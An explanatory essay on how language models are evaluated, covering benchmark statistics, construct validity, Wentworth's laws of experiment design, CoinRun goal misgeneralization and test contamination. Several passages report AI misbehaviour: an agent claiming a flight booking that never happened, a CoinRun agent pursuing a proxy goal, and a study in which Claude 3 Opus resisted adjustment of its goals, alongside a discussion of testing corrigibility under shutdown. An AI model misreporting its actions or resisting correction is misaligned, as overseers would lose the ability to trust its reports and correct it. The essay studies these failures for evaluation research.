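# Why AI Researchers Take Many Measurements Instead of Trusting One Benchmark, and How They Catch Effects No One Expected

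## Benchmarks, experiments and what it means to measure a language model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare models and to check whether a change has made a model better or worse. They usually report the average score, which doesn't show why a model did well. A model can score high on a reasoning test because it reasons well or because it saw the questions during training. Many researchers therefore run several different tests on the same model and consider the results together. They also read what the model wrote and examine its internal activity to look for changes that none of their tests cover.

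### Language models and the ways people change them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the program, and a procedure changes the parameters so that the program gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody has to label the text by hand, so companies could train on more or less anything they found on the internet, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recounts in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

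Developers then train the model further, for instance on examples of helpful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to this later training and to extra computation while the model is answering, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. Outside researchers also change finished models, for example by training them on legal documents or editing their parameters to replace one stored fact with another. Any such deliberate change is an intervention. The simplest way to study an intervention is to test the model before and after it. But the model uses the same parameters for every task, so a change aimed at one behaviour can shift others that nobody was testing.

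The prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. The transcript is the full record of what the model received and what it wrote or did. A chatbot's transcript may be two short paragraphs, while an agent's can run to hundreds of pages. An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps with tools such as a web browser. The model's developer may also want to know what happened in the world, which can differ from what the model wrote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that writes that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

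Transcripts matter because they show what scores leave out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a flight-booking problem that the scoring rule counted as a failure for its model Opus 4.5. The model had found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

### One question, from prompt to average

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks it down into what it is meant to measure (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task (short written answers to word problems) and the metric (an exact match with the correct answer). An invented question in the same style shows how these connect. A baker fills seven boxes with 12 rolls each and has five rolls left over. How many rolls did she bake?

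The tester's software puts the question into a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to end with only the number. The model writes "12 times 7 is 84, plus 5 is 89". A small program picks out the last number, compares it with the stored answer and records a 1 because they match. If the model had written "eighty-nine", a strict program would have recorded a 0. The software repeats this for every question and averages the ones and zeros, so 400 right answers out of 500 give a score of 80%.

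A language model usually picks each token with some randomness, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Careful testers therefore run each question several times.

Exact matching works for arithmetic but fails for tasks such as essays, where many different answers would be acceptable. For these, testers often use an AI judge, a second language model that grades the answer against written criteria. Judges cost less than human experts and can handle free-form text, but they also make errors. Hardt notes that they are biased in their own favour. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that once testers decide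 to automate scoring, they tend to shift towards measuring properties that a machine can score easily, which may not be the ones they cared about.

### Constructs and confounders

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts mathematical reasoning with height. Researchers can measure a person's height directly with a tape measure, but they must infer a model's mathematical reasoning from its answers. A property that has to be inferred in this way is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after.

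Both terms come from psychology. The classic statement of the idea is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which credits the first formulation to a subcommittee of the American Psychological Association on which Meehl had sat with R. C. Challman. The paper defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is reflected in test performance. In its main example, scores on a test X correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no defence, but the claim that test X measures proneness to anxiety does, because the test might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Cronbach and Meehl suggest threatening the students with a loss of money instead. If test X measures academic ambition, the correlation should change.

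Ambition is a possible confounder in that example, an unintended factor that affects a result and that an observer can mistake for the intended cause. The baker question has confounders too. A model might fail it because it misread the formatting instruction, or pass it because its training data contained a near-copy of the question.

Researchers can validate a test of something no one can see by gathering many observations that support one another, rather than relying on a single comparison. Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer as an example. People first judged heat by touch, and they took an interest in the mercury column because its height roughly matched what they felt. They then found that different observers agreed on the reading, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading each time. Later, a theory of molecular motion explained why mercury expands with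 heat. By then, people trusted the thermometer more than touch, even though touch had been the first evidence that it worked.

### How precise a score is, and what that leaves open

Statistics does offer a neat treatment of one kind of doubt about a score. The 500 questions in the example are a sample. Someone could have written 500 others in the same style, and the model would have scored a little higher or lower on them. This is sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose questions come at random from a vast unseen pool, and asks how far the observed average is likely to sit from the average over the whole pool. For questions scored 1 or 0, the standard error is

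SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the average score and n the number of questions. At 80% on 500 questions that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 0.018: 1.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives the usual 95% confidence interval, here from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. A rival model with 83% on a test of the same size has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the two errors combine to about 2.5 points on the difference. The lead of three points could easily be luck. (Comparing the two models question by question usually gives a sharper answer, since they tend to find the same questions hard.)

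The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often break that assumption by asking several questions about one passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage can get all of them wrong. On DROP, which is built this way, Miller found that the correct standard error for Anthropic's models was about three times what the formula gives.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The omission affects rankings. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test scores, re-analyses one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

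The standard error measures only precision. Suppose the model saw a third of the pool, questions and answers, during training, and gets all of those right but only 70% of the questions that are new to it. Its overall average is then one third of 100 plus two thirds of 70, which is 80%. The standard error is still 1.8 points, because the formula uses only the score and the number of questions. The interval from 76.5% to 83.5% is a sound estimate of how the model does on this pool, but it excludes 70%, the accuracy on new questions, which is the figure anyone interested in reasoning would want. A bigger test makes the wrong figure look more reliable, because 2,000 questions from the same pool narrow the interval to between about 78% and 82% but leave it centred on 80%.

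*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across all similar questions, and its uncertainty interval is wider because it allows for chance in which questions were selected. Evaluators often don't make clear which of the two they mean. But even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy only measures performance on questions of that kind. Whether those questions call for reasoning is a matter of construct validity, which repeated sampling can't settle.

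### How one number became the habit

Ranking by benchmark is older than most of machine learning. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the purchase of computers. In 1962 the Auerbach Corporation began to assess machines on prototype tasks, so that buyers didn't have to compare vendors' machines feature by feature.

Researchers on handwriting recognition couldn't tell whose method was better, because each laboratory tested its method on its own data. Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people, and Highleyman later offered to mail copies to anyone who asked. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that one method, whose inventors had recorded 78.4% accuracy, reached 19.6% on the shared data. Highleyman called the collection incomplete and thought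 a proper standard would need more careful design, but other researchers used it as the standard anyway.

In the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored what became the Common Task Framework, in which competitors trained systems on public data and a referee scored their entries. Teams working on speech recognition and machine translation could eventually check their progress every hour, instead of getting results about twice a year. The tasks were narrow and practical, and a system's score was a roughly accurate measure of how well it could do them.

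Raji and colleagues argue that the trouble began when benchmarks came to stand for general abilities. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, came to represent progress in vision as a whole. GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, has "general language understanding" in its name, but its designers chose the tasks from about 30 proposals by colleagues, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world, but whose rooms include a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall. They argue that adding more rooms would not help, and the same objection applies to adding more benchmarks without considering how they relate. They recommend well-defined tests of concrete tasks, together with other methods such as analysing errors and removing parts of a system to see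 what each contributes.

Hardt accepts nearly all the standard complaints about benchmarks but still argues that they drove the field forward. His evidence is that model rankings, which are what matter when choosing between two designs, carried over to other datasets even when scores did not. Models that did better on ImageNet tended to do better on other image collections. When researchers assembled a deliberately messy dataset the same size as ImageNet and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the order of the models stayed the same.

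### A model with no single task

An image classifier from 2012 did one job, but a language model will attempt almost any task someone can put into a prompt, so testers average its scores over many tasks to produce a single ranking. It is unclear what that average means. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises, but a person about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or better. Averaging the two scores gives a point gained on either task the same weight. Hardt adds that these combined benchmarks lack the stability of earlier rankings, and that adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

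An average score is even less informative when a model's abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the leading systems of late 2025 as "jagged" because they answered expert-level science questions but could miscount the objects in a picture. It also reported an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results did not reliably predict how useful or risky a system would be in practice. New tests alone have not closed this gap, and they do not stay useful for long. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks for language models as appearing and being solved "with clockwork regularity".

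Validity has no counterpart to Miller's formula. Bowman and Dahl, whom Raji and colleagues cite, knew of no simple test for whether a benchmark is a valid measure of ability. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". So even when a score's standard error is correct, a researcher still has to ask what the test measured. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that it is usually something other than what the designer intended. And if an experiment runs a benchmark before and after an intervention, the average score can stay the same even though the model has changed a good deal in other ways, including ways that no test measured.

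## The argument that experiments rarely measure what they were designed to measure

John Wentworth's short essay *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022) opens with his experience as a data scientist at a startup and draws two general "laws" of experiment design from it. The startup wanted more visitors to finish signing up on its website, so the team ran A/B tests, showing two versions of a page to different groups of visitors and comparing how many in each group clicked through. Occasionally a change raised or lowered clicks by about 10%, and the team concluded something about visitors, for instance that they cared more about the content of one screen than another. Wentworth came to think that these experiments had mostly measured how slowly the pages loaded.

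### The slow website

Wentworth found the problem by accident while trying to explain why daily sign-ups varied. He checked the server logs and saw that traffic surged several times a day, and that pages then took seconds to load. He remembered only that latency, the delay before a page loads, had far larger effects than anything else the team had seen. The figures he gives, which he admits in a footnote he invented, are that a delay of 300 milliseconds cut clicks by 30% and a delay of several seconds cut them by more than 80%. He asks readers to take the story as true in outline only.

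The delay also explained some of the earlier results. When the team swapped two screens, visitors saw an extra screen before the slow-loading one, which hid part of the wait. This changed the clicks, but the team attributed the change to the content.

Random assignment doesn't prevent this mistake. If visitors were assigned at random, the versions probably did cause the difference in clicks. But the new version changed both the order of the content and when visitors had to wait, and the click counts couldn't show which change mattered. Such a test may be good enough for choosing between the two versions. However, it misled the team about what to try next, and the advantage of the new order might have vanished once somebody fixed the servers.

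The statistics were also wrong. The team had treated each visitor's click as independent, but everyone who arrived during a surge met the same delay, so clicks dropped for all of them. As a result, many findings that had looked significant were noise. Answers to several reading-test questions about the same passage aren't independent either.

The latency explanation also deserves some suspicion by Wentworth's own standard. He saw that clicks fell when pages were slow, but a surge may also bring a different kind of visitor, such as people who follow a link from a news story and never meant to sign up. He doesn't mention a test that slowed the pages for a random half of visitors. But latency also explains the odd results of the earlier A/B tests, and a change of audience would not obviously explain those.

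### How often experiments go wrong in this way

The title of Wentworth's essay "You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring" is his First Law of Experiment Design. Wentworth writes that this held for the very large majority of the experiments he had run. His estimate comes from memory, not from re-examining a sample of experiments with better instruments and counting the failures. It could be too high because people remember the experiments that embarrassed them, or too low because they never learn about the confounders that nobody looked for.

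Wentworth tests the law once, on an abstract about juvenile poison frogs. The researchers had found that activity levels were consistent within families, and they suggested genetic factors as part of the explanation. Before reading further, he guessed that the study had not measured genetics. The study covered 17 frogs and four behaviours. Its methods section described how fathers carry newly hatched tadpoles to pools of water in plants, so siblings might behave alike because they grew up in the same place. His guess was fair, but the abstract had already named a common environment as part of the explanation, and one paper can't establish much about experiments in general.

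Psychology offers better evidence. In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Tal Yarkoni argues that psychologists state their hypotheses in words and then test them with statistics that cover a much narrower set of cases. One of his examples is verbal overshadowing, the idea that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it later. In the original 1990 experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then described the robber were worse at picking him out of a lineup. In 2014, laboratories at 31 sites repeated the experiment with more than 2,000 participants and reported a robust effect in one of the two versions they ran.

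The laboratories tested thousands of people, but all of them watched the same video of one robber and chose from the same set of faces. As Yarkoni points out, this strictly showed only that describing this particular face after this video made it harder to pick out of this lineup. Testing another 2,000 people would not have made the conclusion more general, just as adding questions from a contaminated pool does not improve a benchmark. Yarkoni adds that no competent designer of psychological tests would measure a complex trait with a single unvalidated question, yet most psychologists do the equivalent when they rely on one task and one set of materials. A researcher who is only trying to disprove a theory can use a single video, because a failed prediction counts against the theory wherever it fails, but a successful prediction supports the general claim much more weakly.

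Yarkoni doubts that a result from one video would hold for others, while Wentworth would doubt the explanation even for that one video. A later experiment bears on both doubts. In *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022) filmed a new 25-second scene in which a man steals a handbag from a parked car, and showed it to 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 and 1,000 people aged 60 or over. After 20 minutes of anagrams, half the participants spent five minutes describing the thief and the other half spent five minutes listing capital cities. When the lineup contained the thief, 60.4% of the younger people who had listed cities picked him, against 44% of those who had described him. Among the older people, the figures were 36.8% and 20%. The effect also appeared with this new video, which somewhat weakens Yarkoni's doubt for this example.

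Holdstock and colleagues had also shown half the participants a lineup without the thief, where the right answer was to pick nobody. Neither the 1990 experiment nor the 2014 replication did this. Among the younger people, about 34% wrongly picked someone after listing cities, compared with about 19% after describing the thief. Describing him had made people more reluctant to pick anyone. A measure that combines right and wrong picks to estimate how well witnesses tell guilty faces from innocent ones showed no significant difference between describing the thief and listing cities in either age group. If the lineup always contains the culprit, researchers can't distinguish a worse memory from greater caution. The 2014 replication could therefore confirm the drop in correct picks without showing that anyone's memory had suffered. The question remains open, because an earlier experiment with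 both kinds of lineup found that people who described the robber after a delay were worse at telling faces apart.

### One-bit experiments and the corollary

Wentworth directs the first law mainly at what he calls one-bit experiments, which are designed to answer a single yes-or-no question. Examples include whether one diet leaves mice lighter than another, and whether Muriel Bristol, the tea drinker in a famous statistical anecdote, could tell if the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first.

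A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the researcher gives "yes" a probability p beforehand, the expected information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.29 when p is 0.95, and about 0.08 when p is 0.99. So one bit is the most that such an experiment can deliver. Wentworth argues that in most cases it delivers approximately zero bits about the thing the experimenter wanted to know, because the answer depends on something else.

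A hypothetical example shows when Wentworth would be right. A tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can reason, and knows that models that can reason pass a certain test 90% of the time. If models that can't reason pass only 10% of the time, the result gives the tester about 0.53 bits of information about whether the model can reason. If they pass 80% of the time because they have memorised answers, the result gives about 0.014 bits, and a pass raises the tester's confidence from 50% to only 53%. "Approximately zero" describes the second case well, but Wentworth relies on memory to judge whether most experiments resemble it.

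He also concedes that experimenters nearly always observe far more than one bit. But he complains that they are trained to throw the rest away and report a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if chance alone were at work. The one-bit problem is therefore partly in the reporting, and researchers can fix that part without changing the experiment.

Wentworth acknowledges that some experiments, such as vaccine tests and student physics labs, do measure what they are supposed to measure. His corollary to the first law is that in those cases the experimenter usually understands the situation well enough to predict the result, and so learns nothing from it. Physics students know what the pendulum should do, so if it does something else, they blame the apparatus, sometimes correctly.

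This is the weakest step in the essay. People can understand an instrument thoroughly without knowing what it will show. Parents know what a thermometer measures, and they still use one on a feverish child. In a vaccine trial, researchers randomly assign who gets the vaccine and count infections in both groups, so the meaning of the difference is about as clear as it gets in medicine. Yet a researcher may be 95% sure that the vaccine gives some protection and have no idea whether it prevents 50% or 90% of cases, and a health ministry deciding what to buy needs to know which. The corollary is plausible only for a yes-or-no question in a field where the answer is already familiar.

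Wentworth concedes that the physics lab result does tell students whether they have botched the experiment. Any experimenter can do the same check by first running the procedure on a case with a known answer. If the procedure gives that answer, there is some reason to trust it on a case where nobody knows the answer.

### The second law, and the rats that listened to the floor

The more hopeful Second Law of Experiment Design is that someone who measures enough different things might work out what they are really measuring. Wentworth cites modern work on causality as its theoretical basis, especially Judea Pearl's, in which three or more variables can sometimes reveal causes that two cannot. He would apply the same idea to forecasting. A question about one Russian law may not track the shift in political influence that the forecaster cares about, but a large set of questions might reveal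 the underlying changes they have in common.

He illustrates this with a story the physicist Richard Feynman told in a 1974 speech at Caltech. A researcher named Young built a long corridor with doors along both sides. Rats came in through a door on one side, and Young wanted them to learn to go to the third door down from wherever they started. Instead, they went straight to the door where the food had been the time before. Young painted the doors to match, used chemicals to change the smell after each run, and covered the corridor so the rats couldn't see the room, but they still found the same door. He finally discovered that they recognised the place by the sound of the floor under their feet. When he set the corridor in sand, they could no longer do this and had to learn to go to the third door.

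For decades nobody could find the experiment. Gwern Branwen, in *Feynman's Maze-Running Story*, describes years of searches that turned up a well-known animal psychologist named Paul Thomas Young but no matching work by him. In April 2023 a reader, Frederic Bush, found a lead in a 1935 textbook. Branwen concludes that "Mr Young" was probably Quin Curtis, who wrote theses in 1931 and 1936 and worked in a long research programme on "floor cues" under John Shepard at the University of Michigan. Shepard's rats had learned mazes of up to 29 units, and he suspected that their footsteps resonated differently on different parts of the floor. Curtis covered a concrete floor with an inch and a half of sand, and the rats did much worse.

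Feynman said that later researchers ignored the discovery. Branwen largely agrees but puts much of the blame on Shepard, a perfectionist who published almost nothing. When Shepard finally submitted a full account in 1959, an editor rejected it, saying that psychologists had long known about floor cues. So Feynman's story is based on a real experiment, though he probably got the name wrong.

Young's rat experiment doesn't illustrate the second law quite as neatly as Wentworth suggests. In Feynman's version, Young runs a series of yes-or-no experiments rather than collecting a flood of data. Each experiment removes one more cue and tests whether the rats can still tell. A reader who objected to Wentworth's essay recommended much the same thing, controlling one suspected confounder at a time. Young's series worked because he kept each control in place when he added the next. Feynman stresses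 that if Young relaxed any of his conditions, the rats could tell again. Suppose Young had removed only smell, seen the rats succeed and concluded that they didn't use smell. He would have been wrong if they could use either smell or sound and had relied on sound once smell was gone.

Experimenters can control for a specific cue only if they think of it first. Branwen recounts another case, from Nicholas Rawlins's laboratory at Oxford, where rats seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in colour. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, and it turned out that they were smelling the paint. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who spent time in B. F. Skinner's laboratory at Harvard as a student, remembered that Skinner shut the whole experiment in a soundproof, lightproof box. That removes many cues from the surroundings without anyone having to list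 them, but it works only for questions that can be studied inside a box.

### CoinRun

One of the one-bit experiments on Wentworth's list comes from AI. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by trial and error, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then placed the coin at random to see whether the agent would still go for it. The agent mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. It was still skilled at the game, but it had learned something closer to "go right" than to "get the coin".

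The score alone doesn't show this. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, which looks like partial success. But a program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got the coin 55.50% of the time, because a player heading right often bumps into it. The 3.63-point gap is probably not luck, since the standard error of the agent's score is only about 0.2 points. Armstrong and colleagues thought the agent might have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, so they looked at what it did. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

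Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident. Their agent hit it somewhat more often, which taken alone might suggest a weak attraction to the coin. Their other tests make a strong attraction unlikely. The agent had two parts that learned together, one that chose the moves and one that estimated how much reward lay ahead. Langosco and colleagues gave the second part 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were highest near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them.

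The agent could still have learned either "go right" or "go to the wall at the end", which look identical in an ordinary level. So the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the final wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the part of the agent that estimated reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, and no score for coins collected would have revealed this.

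When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level. The original training had never given the agent a reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, but varying the coin's position slightly was enough to do so.

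Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected to Wentworth's choice of example. In a comment on the essay, he wrote that the interesting question was how the agent would generalise and whether anyone could predict it. That question has many possible answers, so the experiment can yield much more than one bit. He said he had learned far more from the work by asking the researchers for hundreds of videos of agents trained under different settings. This defends CoinRun experiments, as he intended, but it also supports the second law, because the videos contained information that the yes-or-no result left out.

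The wall test is harder to reconcile with Wentworth's argument, because it has a yes-or-no answer and separated two explanations about as cleanly as an experiment can. It worked because Langosco and colleagues had already watched the agent and narrowed the possibilities to two. Yes-or-no experiments seem to do badly when researchers run them before they know what the serious alternatives are.

### Instruments and single experiments

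If experimenters usually overlook what matters, they should want tools that record a great deal whether or not anyone has asked for it, such as Wentworth's examples of the microscope and the server log. He therefore predicts that the bottleneck in science is much more likely to be a lack of new measuring instruments, especially those that produce a lot of detail, than a lack of individual experiments. He compares the microscope with Edward Jenner's trial of the first vaccine. Jenner's trial produced one vaccine, and almost a century passed before Louis Pasteur, who studied bacteria under a microscope, developed the next. Pasteur's method soon led to several vaccines and to pasteurisation. In AI, Wentworth expects the bottleneck to be interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internal activity.

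The comparison favours the instrument because microscopes have served thousands of studies over centuries, while Jenner's trial is a single study. Almost any instrument would lead to more discoveries than one study. Microscopes were also more than a hundred years old when Jenner did his work, and they had not led anyone to a vaccine. Something else was missing, perhaps the idea that particular microbes cause particular diseases. Wentworth offers only one pair, which he chose himself, but a proper test of the prediction would examine many discoveries and identify what had delayed each one.

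The case for rich records is easier to make from individual examples than from a theory about the history of science. Wentworth found something in the server logs that years of further A/B tests on button sizes might have missed, and Armstrong and colleagues needed to see the agent jumping at the wall to interpret their score. Rich records have limits, though. In both cases somebody had to be puzzled enough to look, and anyone who searches a very large record for oddities will find some that are due to chance.

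### What a model writes and what it does

In 2023 Wentworth applied the first law to language models in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, written largely as a dialogue with an invented opponent, Simon Strawman. Simon presents an experiment on corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down without resistance. A user tells the model they need to shut it down to adjust its goals, and asks if that is OK. The model replies that of course it is, and Simon concludes that the model is corrigible.

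Wentworth answers that nobody in this experiment tried to shut anything down. A user would do that by pressing a reset button or stopping the program on the server. Here the user typed a sentence about shutdown and the model wrote one back, so the experiment measures what the model writes when someone raises the subject. Simon has confused a symbol, the words, with its referent, the event they describe. Likewise, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline has no reservation.

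Simon tries again with a system in the style of AutoGPT, a program that has a language model write plans and then carries them out by calling other software. The model's words now have effects, but Wentworth argues that a polite answer to a question about shutdown is still irrelevant, and he sketches a better test. The experimenter gives the system a goal, lets it run for a while, and pauses it. The experimenter then finds where the system stores descriptions of what it has just observed, writes there that the user is trying to shut it down, and lets it continue. If the system forms and carries out a plan that lets the user shut it down, this is clear evidence that the system is at least somewhat corrigible. Wentworth expects that it would pass.

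He cautions that such a result would apply to that system but might not hold for another program built around the same model. It also wouldn't address the dangers that worry him most, those that don't show in a system's visible behaviour.

A second opponent, Gus, thinks of the model as an author who simulates characters, including "User" and "Assistant". Wentworth replies that Gus believes everything the characters say. User may announce a shutdown without attempting one, and Assistant may promise not to resist and then resist. For this case, Wentworth proposes adding a narrator. The prompt describes a scene in which User is about to shut Assistant down, and the model, writing as the narrator, describes what Assistant does. The narrator could also report Assistant's private thoughts, which would give some evidence about deception if one trusts the narrator.

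Wentworth can be too strict about this. One reader who reviewed the essay pointed out that people rely on what others tell them all the time. Someone who writes in a diary that they met John, a chemist, has only John's word that he is one, and is usually right. Much of psychology rests on what people say about themselves. The symbol is often decent evidence of the referent, and researchers can test how good it is for a given model by asking the model what it would do in a situation and then putting it in that situation.

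The same reviewer tried this on a very small scale. In experiments from a 2024 paper, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had resisted an attempt to adjust its goals, and the reviewer considered the set-up free of the confusion Wentworth describes. The reviewer gave Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the paper's abstract with the model's name removed, and asked each to predict how the model would behave. Opus correctly predicted more harmful responses, while Sonnet wrongly predicted that the model would keep to its safe behaviour.

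## How language-model tests come to measure something else

Wentworth relied on memory to judge how often experiments mislead. Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks systematically, though they counted weaknesses in design rather than wrong conclusions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini, a small language model, left 522. The team divided these among 29 experts, who kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each, covering how the researchers defined the property they wanted to test, where the tasks came from, how they scored the answers and what they claimed.

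The review ends with eight recommendations. Most of them answer a weakness that the experts had counted.

| Recommendation | What the experts found |
|---|---|
| Define the property | 78% of papers gave a definition, but 48% of those definitions were contested |
| Measure that property and nothing else | 21% required a structured answer format, which can itself be hard for a model |
| Build a representative set of tasks | 12% used only data that was easy to get, and another 27% did so in part |
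| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | About 40% reused earlier benchmarks or exams |
| Prepare for contamination | No figure |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16% did |
| Analyse the errors | No figure |
| Justify the test's validity | 53% offered some evidence |

Some of these faults lead people to misread the score. AIME, for example, is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers. A test can also track an ability that nobody meant to include. An analysis called BenchMIRT found that a test of bias tracks reasoning.

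The counts are fairly rough. When experts reviewed a sample of 46 papers a second time, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts also recorded what the papers reported, and a test can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. Bean and colleagues themselves call GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, generally valid, although its creators did no error analysis and contamination has probably raised its scores. The review therefore shows that nearly every benchmark paper leaves room for misinterpretation. Finding out whether a particular score misleads, and by how much, requires an experiment on that test.

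### Choosing an answer and producing one

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with four options: London, Paris, Rome or Vientiane. Someone who has never heard of Vientiane can still get the second question right by crossing out the three European capitals. About 40% of the benchmarks in the Bean review use at least some multiple-choice questions.

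*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much multiple-choice options help a model on 670 problems in atmospheric science. In one condition the model chose from four options, and in the other it saw no options and had to write a program to calculate the answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 94.5% of the time, but its programs came within 5% of the right number on only 60% of the problems.

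Luck explains little of this. The usual correction for guessing among four options is

(p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

where p is the share of right answers, and it lowers 94.5% only to 92.7%. Strict marking doesn't explain it either, since accepting any number within 20% of the right one raised the calculated score only to 61.9%. With both adjustments, the gap for six models ran from 20 to 39 points. Some of the stored answers turned out to be defective, and without those problems the gap was 12 to 27 points. The defects had hurt the calculated scores much more than the multiple-choice scores, because a model could still pick the option marked as correct when the marking was wrong.

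The models' responses show that the options helped because a model would often calculate a wrong value and then choose the nearest number on the list, sometimes remarking that its own value wasn't there. Writing a program adds difficulty, but on Ran and colleagues' own problems, models that could code did about as well with a program as in prose. For the weakest models, the gap is better read as an upper limit on how much the options helped.

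Answer options also help some models more than others. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) took five four-option questions about the same passage and put all 20 options into one list. The model had to match each question with a different option. This should not hurt a model that recognises the right answer, but a model that gets there by discarding implausible options now faces wrong options that are plausible answers to something in the passage. The chance of guessing all five correctly also falls from 1 in 1,024 (1/4⁵) to about 1 in 1.9 million (15!/20!).

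On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, the strongest model lost 3 points this way and the weakest lost 24. The longer list of options didn't cause these drops. When Eltahir and colleagues kept the list the same length but replaced the wrong options with answers to questions about other passages, every text model scored at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice.

How much the multiple-choice format matters depends on how someone uses the score. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about that day's BBC news. The chatbots averaged 86.9% when they chose from five options and about 70% when they answered in their own words, but their ranking stayed the same. In Eltahir and colleagues' test, models with similar scores changed places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b led Google's Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points on multiple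 choice but fell behind it when the options were in one list. Multiple choice is therefore often good enough to pick the better of two models whose scores are far apart, but it is a poor way to estimate what share of the material a model knows.

### Test questions in the training data

Most benchmarks are public, so test questions can accidentally get into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for this in four base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. A base model keeps writing after it answers a question, and testers normally cut off the extra text, but this study kept it.

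Given a test question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered it and then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their correct answers. In one programming problem it reproduced the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble". *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts a question as leaked only if the model reproduces all of it, including any options and the stored answer. By that rule, 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K had leaked to ERNIE. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base the figures were 9%, zero and under 1%.

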